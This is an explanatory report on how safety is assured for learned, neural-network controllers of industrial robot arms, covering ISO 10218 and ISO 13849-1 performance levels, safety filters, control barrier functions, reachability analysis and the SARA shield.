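# Safety guarantees for learned AI controllers in industrial robotics: current approaches and the expected time to deployment

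## What must a factory robot prove before people may work near it?

An industrial robot is a programmable arm with three or more axes that handles parts or tools in a workplace closed to the public. Most such arms repeat motions that an engineer has programmed. Some now run on a learned controller, which is software, usually a neural network, that has learned from data how to choose the robot's motions. Factories want learned controllers because they can handle variation, such as parts lying in a heap or a box that arrives crooked. But an arm strong enough to be useful can injure people, and a trained network does not come with evidence that the arm won't.

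Suppose a robot arm in a factory cell moves metal castings from a bin to a tray. A network trained on many earlier grasps chooses the grip and the path, using images from a camera above the bin. A casting jams, and the worker who tends the cell reaches in to free it while the arm is on its way back. Before an employer may allow this, someone has to show that the arm will not break the worker's wrist. In practice, this is the job of the arm's manufacturer and the integrator, the firm that adds the gripper and builds the cell.

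### Terms, and three roles for learned software

Safety engineers use some ordinary words in narrow senses, which *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) collects from industrial standards. Harm is physical injury or damage to health, property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, here the moving arm. Risk combines the severity of the harm with its probability. The operating conditions are the stated limits within which the system must work safely. For the bin-picking cell, these might be five listed types of casting, a lit hall and trained adult workers.

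The standard ISO 13849-1, as reproduced by the component maker IDEC, defines a safety function as a function of the machine whose failure can immediately increase the risk. Stopping the arm when a hand comes near is a safety function. Choosing a good grip normally is not, because a bad choice leaves the casting in the bin, but keeping hold of a heavy casting above someone's foot may well be one.

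Hess and colleagues break the rate of severe harm into a product of four factors:

rate of severe harm = R × E × C × S

R is the rate at which the machine does something hazardous, E the probability that this leads to a critical event (for example, because a hand is in the way), C the probability that nothing brings the event under control, and S the probability that the uncontrolled event causes severe harm. Suppose, for example, that the arm makes a dangerous move once in 100 hours, a hand is in the bin one percent of the time, nothing stops the arm, and one collision in ten breaks a bone. Multiplying these gives one broken bone per 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of continuous operation. Adding a stop that fails once in a thousand demands cuts the rate a thousandfold. For a learned controller, nobody can state R with confidence, so most of the effort goes into the other three factors.

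How much somebody has to prove about a network depends mainly on where in the cell it sits. Learned software can have one of three roles:

- In the task role, it does the work under a conventional safety function. The network picks the grip, and a light curtain (a row of light beams across the opening) stops the arm when a hand breaks a beam, whatever the network commands.
- In the informing role, it supplies information to a safety function. A network finds the worker's hand in a camera image, and conventional logic compares the distance with a limit and stops the arm.
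- In the safety role, it is the safety function. The network itself judges whether the next motion is safe and decides whether to stop.

Safety is easier to prove when a learned controller handles only the task, but only if the task software is really separate from the safety functions. *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer et al., 2025), a handbook on machine controls from the German accident insurers' institute for occupational safety, states that ordinary software must not overwrite safety-related variables and that safety signals must keep priority. A program that enables motion when either the safety logic or the task software approves it breaks this rule. Even when the two are properly separated, the task software can affect safety indirectly by changing how often the safety function has to act. For example, a grasping network that keeps steering the arm toward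 the opening will trigger the stop more often.

A network that only supplies information to the safety logic must meet requirements nearly as strict as those for a network that performs the safety function itself. If it misses a person's hand, the logic calculates correctly, but from a wrong distance, and the arm keeps moving.

### How factories protect people now

Machine builders follow three steps in a fixed order: remove hazards through design, add protective measures against those that remain, and inform and train people about any still left. The protective measures keep most robot cells safe.

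The oldest safeguard is the fence, which lowers exposure (E) by keeping people out. Where people have to enter, an interlocked gate or a light curtain triggers a protective stop, which halts all hazardous motion that the device is assigned to guard against. The emergency stop is separate, and a person triggers it by hand. While someone is teaching the robot or setting it up, its speed may not exceed 250 millimetres per second.

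Fences take space and interrupt the work. When operator and robot are to work in the same space, integrators have two main alternatives (a third, hand-guided control, has the operator lead the arm directly). Speed and separation monitoring measures the distance to the person and slows or stops the arm before the two can meet. In simplified form the distance must be at least

d = v_h (t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + b + m

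where v_h is the speed at which the person approaches, t_r the reaction time of sensor and control, t_s the time the arm needs to stop, v_r the arm's speed toward the person, b its braking distance, and m a margin for measurement error and for an outstretched hand that the sensor has not yet registered. Take a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, an arm that moves at 1 metre per second and stops within 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres, and a margin of 0.3 metres. The required distance is 1.4 metres. If the arm slows to 250 millimetres per second and then stops in 0.1 seconds, about 0.66 metres will do. The formula contains the arm's speed and brakes but nothing about the path it is going to take, which is why the measure works equally well over a learned controller and a programmed one.

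Power and force limiting allows contact but lowers the severity of injury (S). IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* describes two kinds of contact that the integrator has to consider. In quasi-static contact, the arm clamps a hand that cannot get away, and in transient contact, it pushes a body part that can move aside. Force limits usually matter for broad surfaces such as the arm itself, and pressure limits for sharp edges on the tool or workpiece. A learned grasping controller complicates this because its choice of grip determines which edge of the casting points outward. The arm may stay within its force limit and still exceed the pressure limit by pressing a burr into someone's palm.

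ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) avoids the term "collaborative robot". Part 2 states that only an application can be developed and validated as collaborative, and the application includes the workpieces and the task program.

### What the three standards govern

ISO 10218, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), is the safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot as partly completed machinery, without its gripper. Part 2 covers the finished application and the cell, so the integrator would normally be responsible for a learned grasping rule for a particular bin. Where ISO 10218 differs from a more general machine standard, ISO 10218 takes precedence.

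ISO 13849-1 covers the parts of a machine's control system that carry out safety functions, whether electronic, hydraulic, pneumatic or mechanical. It grades each function by performance level (PL), from a to e, with e the strictest. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in all industries. It covers their whole life cycle, from specification to modification, and grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). Machine builders mostly meet IEC 61508 indirectly, by buying safety controllers and scanners that comply with it. The current edition dates from 2010, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of the next.

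The designer can find the level a function needs by using a decision tree with three questions: whether the injury is reversible, whether the person is in the danger zone often or for long, and whether the person can still get out of the way. For the jammed casting, the answers might be a lasting injury, frequent exposure and some chance of escape, which leads to PL d. If there were no chance of escape, the function would need PL e.

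ISO 10218 spares the designer much of this work by giving default levels. The 2011 edition set a general requirement of PL d, category 3, or an equivalent expressed in SIL, and some papers on learned robots still cite it. Part 2 of the 2025 edition instead lists the safety functions one by one. According to IBF Solutions, the default is PL c for the emergency stop and PL d for the protective stop, the enabling function (a switch the operator must hold for the robot to move) and the reduced-speed limit. A designer may depart from a default after a more comprehensive risk assessment. IBF Solutions calls the annex with these levels informative, but ISO's table of contents lists it as normative, meaning it is part of the requirements.

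Part 1 now divides robots into two classes, a change analysed in *New standards for industrial robots* by Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025) of Inail, the Italian workers' insurance institute. A Class I robot has a moving mass of at most 10 kilograms, a top speed of at most 250 millimetres per second and a maximum force of at most 50 newtons. Its construction, not a safety function, must ensure these limits. Its safety functions need only meet PL b. The force limit comes from experiments at the University of Mainz, in which 50 newtons was below the onset of pain for every body area studied. All other robots, including any arm that lifts castings at a useful pace, are Class II. They must still meet PL d, but manufacturers have more freedom in how they reach it.

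### Why a low failure rate is not enough

Each PL corresponds to a range of PFHD, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. The ranges below come from IDEC, and the last column converts them into years of continuous running.

| PL | PFHD (per hour) | Corresponding SIL | About one dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | none | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 11 to 38 years |
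| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

A dangerous failure means that the safety function would not work if someone reached in at that moment, whether or not anyone is hurt. The failure rates are easier to understand across many machines than for one. Among a thousand cells at the weak end of PL d, running day and night, about nine stop functions would fail dangerously each year.

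A safety function is usually a chain made up of a sensor, logic and a part that cuts the power, and the failure rates of these links add up. Three links with a failure rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ each qualify for PL d separately, but together they reach 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is PL c. The chain also cannot have a higher PL than its weakest link. A network in the informing role, such as one that replaces the light curtain in a PL d stop, must therefore meet PL d itself.

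To reach a performance level (PL), a system needs both a low enough probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFHD) and a suitable architecture. The standard sorts architectures into categories by how the system behaves when a part fails. Category B is the baseline. Category 1 relies on a single channel of well-tried, highly reliable components. Category 2 adds a periodic test to the single channel. In category 3, no single fault may disable the safety function, which in practice means two channels. Category 4 must also withstand an accumulation of undetected faults.

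Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures, weighted by how often each occurs, that the system's own checks detect. The sensor maker Keyence's *PL Parameters* lists the bands: below 60 percent counts as none, 60 to 90 as low, 90 to 99 as medium, and 99 or more as high. Category 4 needs high coverage. In category 2, the timing of the test also matters. The test should either catch a fault and make the machine safe before anyone is in danger, or run about a hundred times as often as people use the safety function. If a worker reaches in every ten minutes, the second option means testing about every six seconds.

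Two channels help only if they fail separately. Dirt, overheating or a short circuit can disable both at once, which is called a common-cause failure. For categories 2, 3 and 4, ISO 13849-1 requires the design to score at least 65 of 100 points on a list of countermeasures. The standard's simplified calculation then assumes that 2 percent of dangerous failures have a common cause.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 allows a simpler safety architecture in some cases if the failure rate is low enough. As Ferraro and colleagues read it, a Class II robot may now reach PL d with category 2 if its PFHD stays below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷, or one dangerous failure in roughly 258 years. In *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), the control-system maker KEBA asked whether the draft would bring single-channel safety to robotics.

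No such trade exists for systematic faults, which are in the design from the start, such as a wrong specification, a programming error, or a part too weak for its load. Because they recur whenever the same circumstances arise, rather than at random, they have no meaningful rate per hour. Only a change to the design or the process removes them. ISO 13849-1 addresses them by prescribing ways of working, including a safety plan, a written specification, reviews, software rules that become stricter as the PL rises, and final validation. Hauke and colleagues question the value of even the best failure figures if somebody installs the product in the wrong environment.

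### How strong is the claim?

A safety guarantee is a claim that, under stated assumptions, a defined harm cannot occur or occurs below a specified rate. People use the word "safe" for claims of very different strength, and mixing them causes much confusion about robots with learned controllers.

A worst-case claim rules out the harm as long as its assumptions hold. For example, the separation distance above keeps the moving arm from reaching a person if nobody approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second and the brakes perform as measured. Such a claim does not depend on how likely any event is, but it gives no guarantee when a worker runs and exceeds the assumed speed.

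A probabilistic claim quantifies how likely harm or failure is, as PFHD does. It requires a model of where the randomness comes from. Decades of failure data support such a model for relays and valves, but for a neural network that processes images, the model is an assumption about which images it will receive.

A purely empirical claim is a record of what happened in trials, such as 10,000 picks without a collision. It is not a guarantee, because it does not cover the next pick. Extending it to future picks requires an argument that the trials resemble future use, which turns it into a probabilistic claim and makes that resemblance an assumption to be defended. Most published results on learned controllers are, in themselves, empirical.

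Conventional robot cells combine the two stronger kinds of guarantee. Geometry and braking data support a worst-case argument that the arm stops in time if the stop function works, and PFHD gives the probability per hour that this function fails dangerously. A learned controller in the task role affects neither guarantee, provided the worst-case argument covers every motion the arm can physically make. In the other two roles, the safety argument also relies on assumptions about the network.

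### Why a trained network fits this scheme badly

The scheme starts from a specification. *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a summary of the current standard by the German accident insurers' federation DGUV, lists what the definition of each safety function must contain, including the triggering event, the required reaction and the required performance level (PL). The trigger for a light curtain is easy to specify, because the curtain only has to react when an opaque object thicker than a stated size interrupts a beam. For a camera and a network, the trigger is "a hand in the image", and nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels those are. Developers therefore train the network on examples instead, which leaves the validator without a complete specification to check the result against.

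The training examples have gaps. Hess and colleagues point out that rare cases at the edge of the operating conditions are often the ones that matter for safety, and that they are costly to collect. Conditions also change after training, for example when the factory buys gloves in a new colour or the camera lens slowly clouds. Finally, the network is opaque. An engineer can trace why a relay circuit opened, but can't get a comparable explanation from the weights of a large network. Hauke and colleagues note that simpler models, which people can inspect and correct, sometimes do as well on simple tasks, but in many cases they see no adequate interpretable model for image recognition.

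Hess and colleagues are writing about open environments, such as public roads, where nobody can list all the situations in advance. A fenced cell with five types of casting is much closer to a closed environment. The objection is therefore weaker against a grasping network in the task role, whose surroundings the integrator controls, than against a network that must recognise people, because people vary in ways the integrator cannot control.

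The measures in the previous sections do not catch this kind of error. When a network fails to detect a gloved hand, no component has broken, so PFHD does not change and the self-tests find no fault. Under ISO 13849-1 this is a systematic fault, and a second channel running a copy of the network would miss the same glove in the same image. Developers have remedies, such as training for robustness and methods that explain a network's output. But Hauke and colleagues judge that the resulting risk reduction often cannot yet be quantified well enough, so these remedies are not sufficient on their own for a rigorous safety proof.

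One example is a camera system that detects people but reports with high confidence that nobody is there when the light fails. An ordinary brightness sensor can catch this fault because somebody anticipated it, but it can't catch an error caused by a glove that was missing from the training images.

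## How can a simple safety layer constrain a controller nobody has verified?

Proving that a trained network never outputs a dangerous command is hard, but it may be unnecessary. An engineer can put a much simpler program, called a safety filter, between the network and the motors. The filter checks every command and replaces any that could lead to an injury. The proof then has to cover only the filter, the arm and its surroundings, so the network can remain opaque.

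### How a filter works

A filter needs the robot's state, a list of numbers that is enough to predict what the robot will do next. For an arm, these are the angle and speed of each joint and the positions of anything the arm must not hit. The filter also needs equations for how a command changes the state.

In the form that Hess and colleagues describe, a filter has four parts. The monitor observes the state. The safe set contains states that are harmless now and from which a known control rule can keep the robot out of harm indefinitely. The backup controller is that rule, often simply hard braking. The switch selects the command that reaches the motors. In the bin-picking cell, one cycle might run as follows, many times a second:

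1. The network proposes a command, such as accelerating toward the tray.
2. The monitor predicts the state that would result.
3. If that state lies in the safe set, the switch passes the command unchanged.
4. If it does not, the switch sends the backup controller's command instead.

By induction, this check protects people for a whole shift, not just for one cycle. The arm starts in the safe set, say at rest, and every command that passes the check leaves it in the safe set, where the backup still works. When the network proposes something dangerous, the backup therefore takes over from a state it can handle. The argument doesn't depend on how the network chose its commands, so the guarantee would be the same if someone retrained the network overnight. It is a worst-case guarantee that rests only on assumptions about the arm and its surroundings.

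Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) show in *The Safety Filter* that a filter built on the largest possible safe set reduces performance only as much as safety requires. But they add that computing this filter is infeasible for most robots of practical interest.

In a factory, a filter that protects people is itself a safety function with a required performance level, so proving the filter correct is not enough if it runs on an ordinary desktop computer.

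### Why "not touching anyone" is too weak a rule

An arm moving at 2 metres per second toward a worker's hand, with maximum braking of 5 m/s², needs 0.4 metres to stop. If the hand is 0.3 metres away, the arm has not yet touched it, but a collision is already certain and will happen at 1 metre per second even under full braking. Hess and colleagues call such states potential collision states. A filter that only excluded contact would let the arm enter them.

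The safe set is therefore smaller than the set of harmless states. Finding some safe set is easy, since an arm at rest and touching nothing can stay that way. But an arm confined to that set never moves, and it is harder to find a safe set large enough for the arm to work in.

### Nagumo's condition and control barrier functions

A set from which the state never escapes is called invariant. To prove invariance, nobody has to simulate every possible future. It is enough to describe the set by a function h of the state that is positive inside, zero on the boundary and negative outside. In the 1940s, the mathematician Mitio Nagumo showed that the state stays inside exactly when h is not falling at any point of the boundary:

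dh/dt ≥ 0 wherever h = 0

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) gives the technical conditions, mainly that h is smooth and its slope is nonzero on the boundary.

Nagumo's condition restricts nothing until the state reaches the boundary. A filter that used it alone would wait until the last moment and then brake with full force. A control barrier function spreads the intervention out by imposing a condition everywhere in the set:

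dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive number that the engineer chooses (the general theory allows any increasing function of h that is zero at zero). The inequality means that h can fall no faster than α times its current value. This hardly restricts the arm deep inside the set, and on the boundary, where h is zero, it becomes Nagumo's condition. For h to be a control barrier function, at least one command within the motors' limits must satisfy the inequality in every state. Among the commands that do, the filter picks the one closest to the network's output.

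The braking arm shows how this works. Let d be the distance to an obstacle, v the closing speed and u the acceleration toward the obstacle, so that braking makes u negative. With a maximum braking of 5 m/s², define

h = d − v²/(2·5)

which is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. Since d shrinks at the rate v, and v changes at the rate u,

dh/dt = −v − vu/5

Putting this into the inequality and solving for u gives the filter's rule:

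u ≤ 5(αh/v − 1)

Suppose α is 5 and the network requests +1 m/s² while the arm approaches at 2 m/s. The table gives the filter's response at four distances, all at that speed.

| Distance d (m) | h (m) | Highest permitted u (m/s²) | Command sent to the motors (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | +2.5 | +1, as requested |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 0.4 | 0 | −5 | −5, full braking |

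On the boundary, the rule requires exactly the maximum braking the arm can provide, because h includes the stopping distance. If h were just d, dh/dt would be −v, which does not contain u, so the filter could not distinguish safe commands from unsafe ones.

The choice of α affects when the filter starts to brake. With α = 2, it already requires braking of 2 m/s² at a distance of 1 metre. With α = 20, it still passes the network's command at 0.6 metres and has to brake much harder later. Both values are safe in theory, but the larger one leaves less time to correct an error.

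Hess and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which a robot starts 8 metres from an obstacle at 6 metres per second and its controller never brakes. A plain switching filter does nothing until the robot is 3.6 metres away, then brakes at the full 5 m/s². A barrier filter with α = 2 starts at 6.6 metres and brakes more gently. The robot avoids the obstacle in both cases.

### Finding a safe set for a real arm

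The formula for h takes a minute to derive for motion along a line, but usually nobody can write one down for an arm with six joints, torque limits and obstacles. Ames and colleagues give a general recipe, which is to choose an evasive manoeuvre, such as full braking, and let h be the smallest margin to harm that would occur during it. For the braking arm, this reproduces d − v²/10. For a complicated robot, however, a computer has to simulate the manoeuvre and work out how h changes with every state variable, which requires a lot of computation when there are many variables.

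Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the largest safe set there is. It treats safety as a game in which one player chooses the motor commands to keep the robot out of harm, and the other chooses disturbances, within stated limits, to push it in. A computer lays a grid over all states and works backward in time. At each grid point it calculates

V(x) = min { g(x), max over u of min over w of V(next state) }

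where g is the present margin to harm, u the command and w the disturbance. V is thus the worst margin that will ever occur if both sides play perfectly, and the states where V is not negative form the safe set.

The size of the grid limits this method. With 50 points per variable, a two-joint arm (two angles and two speeds) needs about 6 million grid points. A six-joint arm has twelve variables and needs about 2 × 10²⁰. In 2023, Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous variables, or three joints. Researchers have extended the method by splitting systems into smaller ones and refining the grid only where necessary. Hess and colleagues also note that the calculation introduces numerical errors, so the set it yields is only approximately the largest one.

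Sum-of-squares programming produces a smaller set but gives an algebraic proof. The engineer assumes h is a polynomial of fixed degree, and an optimiser searches for its coefficients. The optimiser proves that an expression is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. Ames and colleagues report its use for lane keeping and cruise control in cars. The method normally requires polynomial equations of motion, but a robot arm's equations contain sines and cosines, which the engineer must first approximate or rewrite.

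Predictive filters need only a small, obvious set of safe states, such as "at rest and touching nothing". In every cycle, the filter computes whether the arm could still reach that set within a fixed time after executing the network's command. If not, it changes the command as little as necessary. In the simulation by Hess and colleagues, a filter that planned 1.5 seconds ahead behaved almost like one that had the largest safe set. However, a robot moving faster than 7.5 metres per second cannot stop within 1.5 seconds, so above that speed the filter finds no plan.

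The computation is therefore done in the control loop rather than at the design stage, and a solver must finish before every deadline. A variant called model predictive shielding needs less computation because it simulates a single fixed backup manoeuvre instead of searching for the best one. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares this design with two related ones by the set of states in which each does not override the controller. SARA, a shield for robot arms near people, also belongs to this family.

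### What guarantee survives if a network learns the safe set?

A neural network can approximate a safe set when a grid would be too large. But Hsu and colleagues warn that a filter whose monitor is a trained network has no guarantee of its own. If the network wrongly marks a state as safe, the inductive safety argument fails at that state.

In *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) tried to preserve part of the guarantee for a small six-joint arm, the Unitree Z1. Their network takes the joint angles and direction of motion and returns the highest speed from which the arm can still stop within 45 time steps without hitting anything. For a version with four moving joints, they computed 600,000 training examples in about ten hours on a 32-core machine. The controller, which was not learned, planned a short way ahead, replanned at every step and had to keep part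 of each plan inside the learned set of states from which the arm could stop safely.

The proof by Lunardi and colleagues requires that the arm can stop from every state in the learned set and that the computer finds the stopping motion in time. If both conditions hold and the model of the arm is exact, the arm never violates a constraint. The set does not have to be invariant. The stopping condition is more forgiving than invariance because shrinking the set to add a safety margin can destroy invariance, but it cannot add states from which the arm is unable to stop. Lunardi and colleagues therefore cut the network's speed limit by a chosen percentage, though they did not prove that any particular cut is enough.

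They sampled 100,000 states near the boundary of the four-joint set, and for 0.91 percent of them the solver found no way to stay inside. The share fell to 0.02 percent under the loosest of their new conditions, which lets the arm leave the set for a while and return. These figures may overstate the set's defects, since the solver can miss solutions that exist. They also cannot be compared with a PFHD, because they don't measure how often the arm visits those states.

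The group then ran 400 simulated reaching tasks per controller, with targets close to obstacles. A controller without any safe set failed in almost 70 percent of the tasks when it planned only 15 steps ahead. The best design with a learned set planned 45 steps ahead and failed in fewer than 2 percent once the safety margin exceeded 30 percent. A controller that had to be able to stop by the end of every plan never failed, but its combined measure of tracking error and effort was more than 30 percent above the optimum, compared with 15 to 18 percent for the designs with learned sets.

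A failure rate of nearly 2 percent is a good research result but far too high for protecting people. In a cell that makes 360 picks an hour, it would mean about seven failures an hour. The group also ran one of its controllers on the real arm, which followed a box in a person's hand without violating any limit. But high joint friction forced the group to plan without feedback from the arm's measured position, and 8 percent of the control cycles took longer than the 10 milliseconds allowed. The group has left using the method to filter learned controllers for future work.

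For now, a learned safe set supports a conditional proof of safety, plus empirical evidence that the condition nearly holds. Requiring that the robot always be able to stop gives a stronger guarantee but slows the work.

### What a filter adds to a safety case

Hess and colleagues connect filters with the functional-safety standards, a link they found missing from earlier reviews. The standards require a demonstrable reduction of risk, and guidance on AI recommends monitoring a learned component and intervening when it leaves its limits, as a filter does. In their formula for the rate of severe harm, R × E × C × S, the filter lowers C, the probability that nothing brings a critical event under control, ideally to zero. The network may behave hazardously as often as before, but this behavior is less likely to cause severe harm.

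The ideal case assumes that the engineer has identified all harmful states, bounded all disturbances and measured everything accurately. Hess and colleagues assume perfect measurement of the state for most of their analysis, to isolate the effect of disturbances on the motion. This is reasonable for joint angles, which arms measure very precisely, but much less so for the position of a worker's hand in a camera image. They acknowledge that in practice a filter can only reduce C, and errors in perceiving people are probably the largest part of what remains.

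A filter also enforces only what someone has specified. If the engineer has specified only distances to the worker's wrist, the filter does nothing about a heavy casting that slips from the gripper. Someone still has to identify the hazards separately. Hess and colleagues hope that one proof could replace the testing of many similar situations, but they say how much effort this would save is an open question. Proving that the safe set is valid may take as much effort as validating the controller would have.

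### The ISO 10218 separation distance as a barrier function

The most direct attempt to join the two fields comes from Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*. They define

h = d_min − C

where d_min is the smallest distance between person and robot that would occur if the robot now made an emergency stop, and C (here a distance, not the probability above) is the minimum separation, 0.25 metres in their tests. This is the braking example again, except that the obstacle moves too.

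The usual way to apply the standard is to assume that the person walks toward the robot at a constant 1.6 metres per second. With the braking (2.5 m/s²) and reaction time (0.15 seconds) from tests by Parma and colleagues, a robot 1 metre from a person may then move toward them at no more than about 0.56 metres per second. For a person known to be standing still, the same formula would allow 1.6 metres per second. Parma and colleagues therefore use the person's measured speed and acceleration instead of the assumed speed.

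Researchers tested the idea on a Universal Robots UR10e arm hung from the ceiling, with a camera that tracks 18 points on a person's body and a radar sensor as a check. In simulations of 15,000 seconds each, three controllers carried out the same pick-and-place task while a recording of a moving person played. The first followed the usual speed limit and could not leave its path. The second used the barrier function and could swerve freely. The third also used the barrier function but could slow down and swerve only within limits.

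| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached | Average speed relative to plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual speed limit | 41 | 100% | 0.15 |
| Barrier function, free swerving | 994 | 62.91% | not applicable |
| Barrier function, limited swerving | 789 | 92.91% | 0.81 |

The barrier function alone does not explain the increase from 41 laps to 789. The baseline had to stay on its path and always assume a fast approach, so the comparison mixes the effects of better information, permission to swerve and the new constraint.

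Using measured acceleration instead of always assuming a fast approach also changes the guarantee, which now depends on a prediction that a person can break by lunging rather than on a worst-case assumption. In a live test, h fell below zero at times when the person moved quickly toward the robot. The arm was sometimes still moving toward the person at these moments because it could not reverse instantly, although it was already braking or turning away. C can be increased to allow for such cases, but the paper's conclusion that the framework "mathematically guarantees safety" holds only as long as people move as predicted.

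### Objections and replies

Critics often say that filters are too conservative. An engineer who cannot compute the largest safe set uses a smaller one, and the robot slows down or stops where it did not need to. The results above show that better sets and better measurements recover much of the lost productivity. However, Parma and colleagues achieved this with a weaker assumption about people, and Lunardi and colleagues with a safe set that nobody has proved safe. Predictive filters, by contrast, enlarge the usable region without giving up the proof, provided the model is right and the solver finishes in time.

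Chattering is a more mechanical problem, in which the arm shakes because the network repeatedly pushes it to the boundary and the backup pulls it back. One remedy is to keep the backup in control for a minimum time, though this reduces productivity somewhat. Barrier functions mostly avoid the problem by intervening gradually. In motorsport tests with human drivers, Oh, Lidard and colleagues (*Safety with Agency*, 2025) found that their filter intervened significantly more smoothly than one that switches at the last moment. But smoother intervention does not stop the network from pushing the arm to the boundary. Lunardi and colleagues note that a controller that takes no account of safety may trigger the backup so often that the task suffers. Some researchers therefore include the filter's expected behaviour in the robot's planning.

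Model error is the most serious objection, because it affects the proof itself. Suppose the brakes in the example have worn and deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5. A switching filter that waits until the boundary, which is 0.4 metres from the obstacle at 2 m/s, now acts too late, and the arm hits the obstacle at about 0.9 m/s. Ames and colleagues reply that the barrier function's inequality also drives the state back into the safe set if noise or modelling errors push it out. This helps only if the boundary is some distance short of the actual harm. In the braking example, h = 0 means the arm stops exactly at the point of contact, which leaves no margin for error.

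It is better to require the inequality to hold for the worst disturbance within stated limits. Here, that means assuming a deceleration of 4 m/s² from the start, which increases the calculated stopping distance from 0.4 to 0.5 metres. Delays and measurement errors need similar allowances. At this speed, a reading that is 50 milliseconds old is wrong by 0.1 metres. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, lists up-to-date state estimates with justified error bounds among the requirements for a safety filter.

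The proof then holds again, but only if the limits are correct, and someone has to establish them by measurement. Gurriet (2020), in *Applied Safety Critical Control*, observed that safety margins in practice were typically set empirically or by rule of thumb. Lunardi and colleagues, for example, chose their margins for modelling errors by hand, and failures became more frequent as they increased the error in the arm's simulated mass properties.

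Finally, constraints can conflict. For example, if a worker approaches from the left and a steel fixture stands on the right, the optimisation has no solution when no command satisfies both constraints. The limited-swerving controller that Parma and colleagues built then drops the other constraints and brakes as hard as the motors allow. A missed deadline is a less serious problem. Their solver failed to finish within 2 milliseconds in 0.0004 percent of cycles, or about seven times an hour, and the arm then repeated its previous command. At 2 metres per second, the arm travels 4 millimetres in one such cycle.

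A robot can satisfy its safety constraints at every step and still reach a state where it can no longer satisfy them. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021) gives the example of prey that avoids each individual predator but still ends up surrounded by the pack. This matters less for an arm bolted to the floor, because speed and separation monitoring requires only that the arm stop before a person reaches it, not that it move out of the way. As long as the filter has always kept enough distance to stop, braking resolves most conflicts. Braking is much less effective for a robot that has to keep moving to stay upright.

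## How does a learned robot arm avoid hitting a person, with proof?

A predictive filter passes a command only if the robot could still reach a safe state afterwards. Jakob Thumm, Matthias Althoff and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich developed the SARA shield, a predictive filter for an arm with a person beside it. Its safe state is a standstill. In its original form, the shield guarantees that, even in the worst case under stated assumptions, the arm has stopped before the person can touch it, whatever the learned controller proposes.

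Thumm and Althoff designed the shield for controllers that learn by reinforcement learning (*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, 2022). In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and gradually changes its behaviour to get more of a numerical reward. At first it moves almost at random, so an arm without a shield is especially dangerous during training.

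### One control cycle

The agent proposes target joint angles for the arm every 200 milliseconds, and the shield checks the motion every 4 milliseconds, or 50 times per proposal. If the shield checked only once per proposal, each check would have to ensure that another 200 milliseconds of motion was safe. A person moving at 2 metres per second covers 0.4 metres in that time, so the arm would have to stay that much farther away.

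In each cycle, the following happens:

1. A planner turns the agent's proposal into an intended trajectory, which specifies where the arm will be at each moment.
2. The shield takes the next 4 milliseconds of this trajectory and appends a failsafe trajectory, which brakes the arm to a standstill along the same path.
3. The shield divides the time until standstill into short slices and computes, for each slice, everywhere the person's body parts could be and everywhere the arm could be.
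4. If the two never overlap within a slice, the arm executes the 4-millisecond step. If they do, it continues on the last failsafe trajectory that passed the check.

The reachable set of a person or an arm is all the space they could occupy within a given time. Nobody can compute this set exactly in general, so the shield uses a larger one that is certain to contain it. The shield may therefore stop the arm needlessly, but it can't miss a possible contact. It represents each body part and each link of the arm as a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, because a computer can test very quickly whether two capsules overlap. *SaRA* (Schepp, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes the underlying software, which takes a few microseconds to predict where a person could be. Thumm and Althoff's complete check took half a millisecond on average on a laptop.

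The capsules also have to cover the motion between two points in time, because an arm can be clear of an obstacle at both and still hit it in between. *LARC* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) handles this by placing a capsule around each link at the midpoint of an interval and enlarging it by the farthest the link can move in half that interval. In 160 simulated trajectories, the method approved none of the 21 that collided. It also rejected 27 of the 139 in which a dense sample of positions showed no collision, so using it probably reduces productivity somewhat.

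The failsafe trajectory brakes much harder than the arm does in normal operation. With the settings from 2022, a joint turning steadily at 2 radians per second would take about 1.1 seconds to stop within the gentle limits for ordinary motion, but about 0.23 seconds within the manufacturer's physical limits. Stopping sooner matters because the person's reachable set keeps growing until the arm is at rest.

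### The proof, and an example

As with other safety filters, the proof uses induction to show that at every step the arm is either at rest or has a verified way to stop from where it is.

The arm starts at rest, so the claim holds at the beginning. Suppose it holds at some step. If the new check succeeds, the arm executes 4 milliseconds of the intended motion and reaches the start of the failsafe trajectory, which that check also cleared. If the check fails, the arm continues on the older failsafe trajectory, which an earlier check cleared to standstill. In both cases, the claim holds at the next step.

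The older check is still valid after the person moves because it included every place the person could reach by the time the arm stopped, so the arm needs no new measurement to stop safely. If the tracking system fails and reports the failure, the arm can brake along the trajectory it already has.

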